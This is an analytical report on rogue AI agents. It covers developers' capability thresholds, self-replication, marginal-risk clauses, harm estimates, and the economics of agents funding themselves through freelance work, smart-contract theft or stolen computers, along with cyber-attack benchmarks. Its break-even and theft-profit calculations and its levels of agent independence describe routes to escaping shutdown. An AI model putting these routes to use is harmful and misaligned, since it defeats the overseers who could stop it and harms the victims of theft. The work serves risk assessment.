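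OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results and makes a recommendation, so test scores alone don't decide the matter. A company may also have to act without knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model.

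Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. The first applies when AI can help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and the second when it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third applies to AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth applies when AI can replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or when AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation.

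The table compares some of these with the four parts of an exact threshold.

| Threshold | Harm | Success rate | Budget or resources | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Cyber operations without the present limits on scale | Not stated | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened targets", on one of two routes |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | New attacks on many critical systems, or from only a broad goal | Not stated | No human help | Hardened targets |
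| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" help | A novice with basic technical training | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | An event as bad as COVID-19 or worse | Not stated | For example, a skilled team with millions of dollars | Not stated |
| Anthropic, automated research | Progress fast enough to bring on other threats | Full replacement of staff | Within a factor of five of competitive cost | Not applicable |

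All of these are absolute in that none depends on how capable the best model is. When the companies compare a model with other tools, they use tools from a fixed date. OpenAI uses 2021, and for new weapons Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline moved, each year's models would make the next year's look less dangerous.

Neither company specifies a success rate or a budget, so it is unclear whether one success in a hundred at a dollar a try is enough. An agent that can harm only unpatched systems would fail OpenAI's test of operations against reasonably hardened targets. It might still reach the High level by the other route, automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", but that depends on whether an old flaw with an available patch counts as relevant.

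According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cyber security in April 2026, added safeguards and restricted some access to trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in six runs out of ten, compared with two for GPT-5.5. No corresponding protocol applied to it because Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

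### How replication stopped holding up releases

A rogue agent that can copy itself is harder to shut down, and both companies once gave that ability a larger place in their policies. OpenAI used to group it with other abilities under "Model Autonomy", but split up that group in the 2025 version of its policy. Self-improvement became a tracked category, while "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became a research category, which OpenAI studies without attaching a release condition. OpenAI explained that the threat models for replication and for long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive, but that both could qualify later.

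*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that required safeguards at ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" instead, and version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic's announcement of version 2.0, reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, explained that reaching the checkpoint would lead to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require higher standards. The post itself criticizes the change, calling self-replication "already concerning" and asking why Anthropic had replaced it with the ability to do AI research, which seemed far more dangerous.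 *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the older policy covered a model's own escape as well as theft by outsiders, while the new one covered only security.

In the introduction to the 2026 policy, Anthropic justifies the latest rewrite by arguing that no single company can keep risk low while others do less, and that it is too early to specify in detail which tests should show that a model has crossed a threshold. Neither reason is specific to replication. The threshold for sabotage by misaligned systems, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, does address part of the second critic's complaint, but it covers systems with access to high-stakes settings, not copies running on somebody else's computers.

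OpenAI's reason concerns how well people understand the risk, and is not evidence that replication is harmless. OpenAI also defines the category narrowly. It includes surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, but only where the agent causes severe harm without using capabilities from the tracked categories. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers would therefore fall under cyber security. This makes replication look less important than it is, because much of its danger comes from its effect on the thresholds for other capabilities. The agent that succeeded once in a hundred tries had a 17 per cent chance of eventual success when each try carried a 5 per cent risk of ending its operation. If spare copies reduced that risk to 1 per cent, its chance of success would be 50 per cent, with no improvement in its skill at theft.

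The cyber category does include some protection against agents themselves. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is true of the main thresholds, which require such safeguards for a model at the High cyber level before large-scale internal use. But under long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a broader possible response, which would require a report on misalignment safeguards for a model at High or Critical in any tracked category.

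### When rivals have released something similar

Both companies also have provisions for when a competitor is less careful. Under a marginal risk clause, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

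In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The 2026 policy explicitly gives up that approach. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It says this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

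When Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high absolute risk, it can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little. It must then publish an analysis of how it compares with competitors, the benefits, and its efforts to warn the public and promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge large absolute risks even when its own share is small. If it is clearly the first to build a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

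These clauses don't alter the capability thresholds. A model that meets the High definition still meets it after a rival releases something similar. But once a model has crossed a threshold, the amount of risk its developer may accept can depend on what rivals have released. An absolute rule limits the total risk, or the risk from the developer's own model, while a marginal rule limits only the risk that its release adds. Suppose the first release of a dangerous system adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each similar release after it adds 0.2. If each later developer may add up to 0.25 points, ten of them can bring the total to four points without breaking the rule.

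The marginal argument, that a model adds little risk if equally capable ones are already available, is strongest for misuse by people. A criminal who can already use one model gains little from a second that is equally good, so withholding the second protects few victims. The argument is much weaker for rogue agents, because each poorly contained system is another source of escaped agents, in addition to those that escape from other companies. The added harm could be smaller if the agents would all attack the same few unpatched targets, but a developer would have to show that.

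OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage, because two companies that both obeyed it could not keep undercutting each other's safeguards. But a third company with no such rule could still lower the level of protection that both have to exceed.

### Gross harm and net harm

Anterola and colleagues want to replace these varied thresholds with a common minimum that outsiders can check. For misuse, they start from expected harm. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and estimate for each the yearly number of attempts (*N*), the chance of success (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*). The harm AI adds is the difference between *N* × *P* × *h* with AI and without it, summed over all ten.

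Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would increase the number of attempted attacks by 2 to 20 per cent, depending on the kind of attack, and raise the success rate of the less sophisticated ones. They calculate that the model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through its developer's servers. Their estimate varies with who can use the model.

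| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use in defining catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that the comparison is only rough, because the Californian figure applies to damage from a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. To bring the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows.

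The $67.9 billion is gross harm. It assumes that AI gives defenders no help, although a model that can find weaknesses can also help to fix them. About 73 per cent of the total, $49.65 billion, comes from common crimes such as phishing, fraudulent business emails and ordinary malware, against which Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. They therefore recalculated the total with defence cancelling part of that harm. The total falls to $55.5 billion if defence cancels a quarter of it, $43.1 billion if it cancels half and $30.7 billion if it cancels three quarters. Cancelling all of it still leaves $18.25 billion, nearly all from attacks on large organisations. So within their model, assuming that defenders get no help greatly inflates the estimate, but the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion with or without that assumption.

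The remaining $18.25 billion depends on a weakly supported 60 per cent success rate for attacks on large organisations. Anterola and colleagues chose that rate because Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six runs out of ten, but that network had no active defenders. They also estimate the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each step, which gives 8.4 per cent and reduces the $18.25 billion to about $2.8 billion. If cybercrime also costs only $100 billion a year, the low end of the interval, the estimate falls to about $0.55 billion, below the reference. The conclusion reverses only when all three changes are made together, which gives some reassurance that the estimate exceeds the reference but very little about by how much.

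The offsets reduce only the harm that AI adds, but better defence would also reduce the $500 billion of cybercrime that happens anyway. If the same models helped defenders to cut that by 13.6 per cent, the net harm would be zero, and a larger cut would make the models beneficial on balance. This is possible, but defenders would have to install the improvements, and the organisations that did so would not necessarily be the ones at risk. Even if the world benefited overall, an agent could still be well above the threshold for disrupting a group of unpatched hospitals. The danger threshold depends on the protections that the targets actually have, including any AI they already use.

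Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum on whether a model can complete The Last Ones at all, not on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model does so within 100 million tokens per run, over a number of runs fixed in advance. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the requirement, they ask that the lower end of a statistical interval for the success rate be above zero. With the interval they chose, however, a single success always meets that condition. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of success per run would cross their threshold about 10 per cent of the time in a test of ten runs and 63 per cent of the time in a test of a hundred. The open-weight model Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten runs in the joint American and British test, so it would already meet the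 threshold if the testers used the same token limit.

Two of the model's assumptions fit rogue agents badly. It ties the number of extra attempts to the number of attacks people already make, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that an agent running at machine speed could make many more. They also assume that an AI model available only to its developer's staff would cause almost no harm, including through insider misuse or theft. Yet an unreleased AI model drove most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

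## Earning enough to keep running

A rogue agent needs computing power, and if it pays for that power, it stops when its money runs out. A self-funding agent earns at least as much as it costs to run, without a human sponsor. Self-funding loosens a limit on other harms, though it is not a serious harm in itself. The danger threshold depends on a budget *c*, and a self-funding agent can keep spending for as long as it keeps earning. It could then afford the hundreds of attempts that an attack with a 1 per cent success rate may need.

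### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue *R* over some period, such as a week, at least covers its operating costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

- Inference is the cost of running the AI model. An agent that uses somebody else's service pays for each token, and one that hosts an open-weight model pays for the chips.
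- Tools are the outside services that the agent pays for, including other AI models.
- Cloud is the rent for servers and storage.
- Transactions are the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- Retries are the computing and service calls that the agent wastes on failed attempts.

A failed model call is also inference, so the inference term has to leave out failed calls or the sum counts them twice.

The condition concerns averages, so an agent that meets it can still run out of money in a bad week. Qu and colleagues therefore expect such an agent to hold reserves. They also point out that few tests measure revenue and cost together, though an agent may complete a paid task and still lose money on it. Running costs vary widely. Some agent software uses huge numbers of tokens, while the developer MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous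 use.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues treat independence as a progression and place self-funding at the second of four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and break even | Somebody shuts down the one machine or account it runs on |
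| 3. Replicating | Start copies elsewhere and pass on its memory and keys | Defenders remove copies faster than it starts them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own tools and methods, and test the changes | No single organisation can |

A level 2 agent can be rich and still easy to stop. Money becomes much more useful at level 3, when the agent can spend it on new machines.

An agent can't open a bank account because it has no legal identity, so Qu and colleagues expect it to use cryptocurrency. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and no bank can close it. Some companies already sell access to AI models and cloud servers for cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues conclude that every part of a level 4 agent exists in some form, but they don't claim that anybody has built one. In April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support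 themselves for long periods in realistic conditions. Long jobs are especially hard because an agent builds on its own earlier output, so small mistakes accumulate.

### Earning by lawful work

The best evidence on lawful earning comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) of whether AI agents can do paid freelance work from start to finish. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test contains 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had been paid to complete, in fields such as design, architecture, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and paid $200, while the mean payment was $632.60 because a few projects were much larger. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's to judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation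 rate is the share of projects that pass.

In the first tests in Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index*, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, which would be six accepted projects out of 240. The paper puts its earnings at $1,720, against $143,991 for the freelancers. That is about $287 per accepted project, less than half of what the average project paid, so Manus mostly succeeded on lower-paid work. It earned about $7 per project attempted. The tests allowed agents to spend up to $30 per project, and an agent that used close to that would have lost most of what it spent.

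Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, which had a budget of up to $150 per project. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) identifies two other models in Anthropic's comparison as Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8 per cent.

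If clients pay only for acceptable work, an agent breaks even when its average spending per attempt equals its automation rate times the price of a project. The table gives this break-even spending for a typical project and for one at the mean price.

| AI system | Automation rate | Spending limit per project | Break-even spending at $200 | Break-even spending at $632.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $5 | $16 |
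| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $13 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $17 | $53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $32 | $100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Not stated | $83 | $261 |

Projects can spend less than their limits, and the Center for AI Safety set the July limits so that most would. Actual spending could therefore be above or below break-even. Fable 5.2 has much more room to break even than its predecessors, but a rogue agent outside an AI company probably could not run it. If open-weight models trail by about four months on freelance work, as they do on general tests, such an agent would have been at roughly Fable 5's level in November.

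These calculations favour the agent in one way, because Scale AI left out projects that need direct contact with clients, and the projects it kept came with a written brief. A real freelancer has to find customers, agree on the work and handle complaints. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that tasks in the RLI and similar tests are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can automate whole professions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

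A rogue agent also has to know which of its work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Its automated judge, tuned on older models, passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. If an agent relied on this judge, clients would accept at most about one in three of its submissions, and few would come back.

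However, Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that self-funding is too difficult by pointing out that an agent can specialise in whatever is profitable, or run only when there is profitable work. The RLI results support this, since success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. An agent could therefore look for jobs that it can finish in minutes but that pay for many hours of human work. The Center for AI Safety gives some digital art and coding as examples.

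But a rogue agent would compete for jobs with everyone else who has a similar model. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper in which Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. Education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. This would make it easier for a rogue agent with no job history to find work, but it would have to compete on price. At half the median price, Fable 5's break-even spending falls from $32 to $16.

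A few agents have apparently made money already. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would have covered the $168 cost of running an agent for a week at a dollar an hour, but the LinkedIn post is a weak source and the agent's actual costs are unknown. Other agents have raised money by issuing novelty cryptocurrencies. Qu and colleagues consider these agents fragile because most depend on one source of income that a change in a platform's rules could end.

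### Earning by theft

Researchers can measure theft from smart contracts more directly than freelance work. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. The program can hold money and pay it out automatically according to its code, and a flaw in that code may let a stranger take the money. Researchers can copy the blockchain into a simulator, let an agent attack the copy, and see how many dollars it would have taken.

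Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench in this way, in a project with Anthropic and the research programme MATS. It contains 405 contracts, on three blockchains, that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The researchers excluded thefts that depended on tricking people or on stolen keys. In each test, an agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw in a contract and write a working attack. It began with a million units of the blockchain's own currency and succeeded if it finished with at least 0.1 units more. The researchers gave ten AI models eight attempts at each contract and counted the best one. Together, the models succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

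Because the models may have read about some of these thefts during training, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at 34 that happened after the models' training data ended. Three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, succeeded on 19 and took up to $4.6 million in simulation. Two of the flaws accounted for 92 per cent of the value. The best models' simulated revenue had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but that trend depends on so few large thefts that it could easily have looked different with another set of contracts.

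None of these results measures profit, because Xiao and colleagues chose contracts with flaws, and a real thief would first have to find such contracts. To estimate the cost of searching, they started with all 9,437,874 contracts put on one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, between April and October 2025. They kept those that implemented a standard kind of token, had traded in September, had published source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading, which left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. On 3 October 2025, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each tried once to exploit every contract, again only in simulation.

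Each model found two flaws, worth $3,694 together. GPT-5 was cheaper to run, and its costs per successful attack were:

| | Whole scan | Per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Cost of running GPT-5 | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Net profit | $218 | $109 |

In October 2025, a publicly available model could steal just about enough to cover the cost of searching for flaws to exploit. The average run cost $1.22, but the agent needed more than 1,400 runs for each flaw it found. Xiao and colleagues regard the cost as a rough upper bound, since a thief could use better filters to skip contracts unlikely to have a flaw.

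A profit that rests on two finds is very uncertain. If an agent finds two flaws per scan on average, and the finds are independent, it would find fewer than two in about 41 per cent of scans. With only one flaw of average value, it would lose about $1,600. It would find nothing in about 14 per cent of scans, and an agent that had spent its last $3,476 on such a scan would then be broke.

### Falling costs and rivals

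The $109 profit depends on costs, which fall for everybody, and on revenue, which varies with who else is looking for the same flaws. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a Claude model needed for a successful attack fell by 22 per cent with each new generation, or about every two months. If the cost of the whole search falls at that rate, the cost per exploit will drop from $1,738 to about $825 after six months ($1,738 × 0.78³).

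| Months later | Cost per exploit | Profit if revenue stays at $1,847 | Profit if revenue halves | Share of revenue needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,738 | $109 | −$815 | 94% |
| 6 | $825 | $1,022 | $99 | 45% |
| 12 | $391 | $1,456 | $532 | 21% |

If competition doesn't change, the profit after six months is more than nine times as large. If stronger rivals or auditors have taken half the revenue by then, the profit is about $99, slightly less than at the start. If they halve the revenue again over the next six months, the profit is $70. An agent can keep funding itself as long as its revenue falls no faster than its costs.

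The cost projection is uncertain. The fall of 22 per cent every two months is for successful attacks, but most of the money in the scan went on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing, and the cost of those searches may not fall at the same rate. However, Xiao and colleagues also report a total fall of 65.8 per cent in just under six months, more than the 53 per cent that the table assumes. The two-monthly rate is equivalent to about a 4.4-fold fall a year, slightly slower than the fivefold to tenfold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for AI tasks in general.

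Other people also found the two real flaws, which is good evidence of competition. The more valuable flaw was worth about $2,500 at the time of the scan and would have been worth almost $19,000 in June. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging a rescue with the security group SEAL, an anonymous well-meaning hacker removed the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers could not contact the developer of the other contract, and four days after their agent found its flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

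A real thief running GPT-5 on 3 October might have beaten both of these people. But if somebody else had taken the money from either contract first, the scan would have lost money. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also found the same two flaws, so agents that use similar models, including copies of one agent, are likely to compete for the same money. A rogue agent that makes a hundred copies multiplies its costs by a hundred, but the copies share one pool of flaws unless they can find new kinds of target. An agent might therefore earn enough to keep running but not enough to grow.

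The defenders' best system, *d*, can reduce an agent's ability to fund itself if someone uses it to find and close the flaws first. By contrast, a better system in a laboratory does not protect an unpatched hospital from disruption. But to limit the agent's income, defenders have to use their better system on the same small contracts that the agent is scanning, and as costs fall, the agent needs a smaller share of the revenue to keep running.

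In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 200 past thefts from smart contracts, after telling them which function contained the flaw and the type of flaw. A model's score was the share of the original thief's profit that it took. GPT-5.5 scored 43.7 per cent at $2.39 per case, and the weaker, open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6 per cent at $0.37. The two were about equal on easy cases, and GPT-5.5 was clearly better on harder ones.

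The gap was larger when the models had to identify the flaw themselves, which GPT-5.5 did in 37.5 per cent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 22.6 per cent. But DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.05 per case and GPT-5.5 cost $1.30, so DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about one-sixteenth as much for each flaw it identified. All these contracts had a flaw, so the test doesn't show how much time an agent would waste on sound ones. Still, an agent behind the frontier can probably spend much less and lose only part of the revenue, unless a stronger rival has already taken it.

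Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) updated SCONE-bench in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, which shows how much a stronger rival could take. In May, they tested Anthropic's models on 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, again with eight attempts each. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next best model. The simulated revenue of Anthropic's models had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. Thieves had already exploited these contracts too, so the $35 million leaves out the cost of finding them. The difference between models comes largely from one or two contracts.

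Stronger models also take more money from the same flaw. In the original study, GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one contract, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by looking for everything else the flaw affected. If defenders or competing thieves use models like these, the money will often be gone before weaker agents reach it. But Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it could write attacks, so few people could use it to protect small contracts. Cheng and colleagues expected models of its level to become widely available within six to twelve months, which would help rogue agents and their rivals at about the same time.

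### What the simulation leaves out

An agent cannot spend the profit it makes in a simulator, and the break-even condition has no separate term for the cost of laundering stolen money. Blockchains are public, so a company that sells computing power might refuse payment from a wallet that received stolen funds. On the October 2025 figures, laundering that cost 6 per cent of revenue would wipe out the $109 profit. Six months later, an agent could lose 55 per cent of its revenue to laundering and still break even if revenue were unchanged, but only 11 per cent if revenue had halved. This objection is therefore very strong against the original result and weakens only if the agent's other costs fall faster than its revenue.

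Identity checks hinder lawful work more than theft. An agent that takes freelance jobs needs an account that the platform can suspend, and usually some way to receive ordinary money, while an agent that steals cryptocurrency receives it straight into a wallet. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent set up to maximise revenue could drift into crime because crime pays better, and strict identity checks might add to that pressure by closing off honest work. They suggest that defenders watch for unusual automated purchases of computing power and make it possible to freeze an agent's funds. Since nobody can switch off the wallet itself, such measures would probably have to work through the companies that accept its money.

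The simulator also gave each agent a million units of currency to start with, which a real agent is unlikely to have, and some attacks may need a large sum up front. It included no real competitors. The tests therefore show that GPT-5 could find and use the flaws at that price, but not that an agent could have earned enough to keep running. They may also understate what agents can earn, because GPT-5 is now an old model and the contracts came from a single blockchain.

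### Agents that pay nothing

An agent that runs on stolen computing power has no inference or cloud bills, because its victims pay them. If it also needs no paid tools, it breaks even with no revenue. WannaCry spread this way, using its victims' electricity and hardware whether or not anyone paid the ransom.

Such an agent can also skip a step in the progression that Qu and colleagues describe. It could copy itself from one stolen machine to another (level 3) without ever having funded itself (level 2). To do this, it must break into computers faster than their owners remove it. The computers must also be powerful enough to run its model, so an agent that can steal only ordinary ones may have to use a smaller, weaker model.

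Failure to earn enough money is therefore reassuring only about agents that have to pay for the machines they run on. A rogue agent could also run on stolen machines most of the time and rent better ones when it needs them. In that case even the small and unreliable profits in the SCONE-bench scan would be useful, because they would not have to cover all its costs.

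## Breaking into computers

An agent that runs on stolen computers first has to break into them, and the skill this takes depends mostly on whose computers they are. Hard targets have owners who have fixed the known weaknesses and watch for intruders, so an attacker has to find a new weakness and act before anyone responds. Soft targets have at least one known weakness that nobody has fixed, like the unpatched hospital computers that the WannaCry worm infected in 2017.

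A lead in capability is worth much more against hard targets than against soft ones. CAISI rates the cyber ability of AI models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The simplest formula with that property gives a model with rating *C* the following chance against a target of difficulty *D*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *C*)/400))

Suppose a frontier system is 400 points ahead of a rogue agent.

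| Difficulty of the target, compared with the frontier system's rating | Frontier system succeeds | Rogue agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 800 points higher | 1% | 0.1% |
| Equal | 50% | 9% |
| 800 points lower | 99% | 91% |
| 1,200 points lower | 99.9% | 99% |

In every row, the frontier system's odds of success are ten times the agent's. Against a target with the same rating as the frontier system, it succeeds more than five times as often as the agent. Against the easiest target, their success rates differ by less than one percentage point. A formula that reduces many skills to one number can't predict particular results, but it does show that a lead on difficult tasks need not carry over to easy ones.

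### Tests on difficult flaws

ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, tests AI models on 41 flaws in V8, a component of Chrome, Edge and many other programs. V8's developers have fixed all 41. The testers give a model the flawed version of V8 and the fix, and ask for a working attack. A program then checks the attack against 16 milestones, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses.

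Cheng and colleagues reported in May 2026 that every model tested could reach the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard tooling, though one did on two flaws with private tooling. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts. On one flaw, Mythos Preview's attack worked almost every time, whereas publicly known attacks had been unreliable. Reliability matters because a real attacker may get only one try.

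When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, the leading American models were far ahead of the open-weight ones. The leading models averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, while Kimi K3 earned its score entirely from milestones short of full code execution. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score at its release in September, so ExploitBench can no longer measure how far ahead the leading models are.

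ExploitGym covers more software. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities collected 898 flaws that had already been fixed in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. They gave each model two hours per flaw, with some of the software's protections switched off. Mythos Preview wrote a working attack that used the intended flaw on 157 tasks, about ten times as many as the 15 by Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from two months earlier. When Cheng and colleagues also counted attacks that used some other flaw, the totals rose to 226 and 36, about a sixfold difference. The smaller ratio is more relevant because an intruder can use any flaw that works.

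Opus 4.6's low score on ExploitGym is also a reason for concern. A model from February could break into widely used software in 36 tasks, at least with some protections off, and WannaCry needed only one flaw. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, but it might not get the same score on ExploitGym.

Finding flaws that nobody knows about is harder still. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in four grades on real software and hardware.

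| Grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The largest gain was on the easy challenges, which seems to contradict the idea that a lead matters less there. But GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, so the grades may not track difficulty for AI models very well. Many models can't solve even the easy challenges. Irregular found that Kimi K3 made progress on the set but produced no verified solution.

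A working attack on an up-to-date browser could reach a large share of the people who use it, while breaking into a poorly defended system usually exposes one organisation. If defenders fix such browser flaws before a weaker agent exploits them, they can prevent it from causing far more harm than it otherwise could.

### Attacks on whole networks

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, tests whether a model can complete a 32-step attack. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In the April test, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Anterola and colleagues used a figure of six out of ten for the same model, but with ten runs each, chance could easily produce that difference.

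AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it network access. In a joint evaluation, AISI and CAISI used the same words about Kimi K3, which had completed a simulated network attack once in ten runs. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

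On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 flaws and Kimi K3 on none, but evaluators described the two models' ability against a poorly defended company in the same terms. Kimi K3 was still less reliable, although its one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

AISI's harder network, used in the December test, separates models much more sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, while both Astra models passed in every completed run (11 and 12 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The network, called Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing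 it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### Where a cheap model does nearly as well

Huang and colleagues sorted the cases in CyberChainBench, the test of theft from smart contracts, by how long a person would need to write the attack. Easy cases would take under 30 minutes, medium cases up to two hours, and hard cases longer. The scores are again shares of the original thief's profit.

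| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.8% | 41.8% | 40.3% |
| Medium | 50.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Hard | 33.2% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Cost per case | $2.39 | $4.45 | $0.37 |

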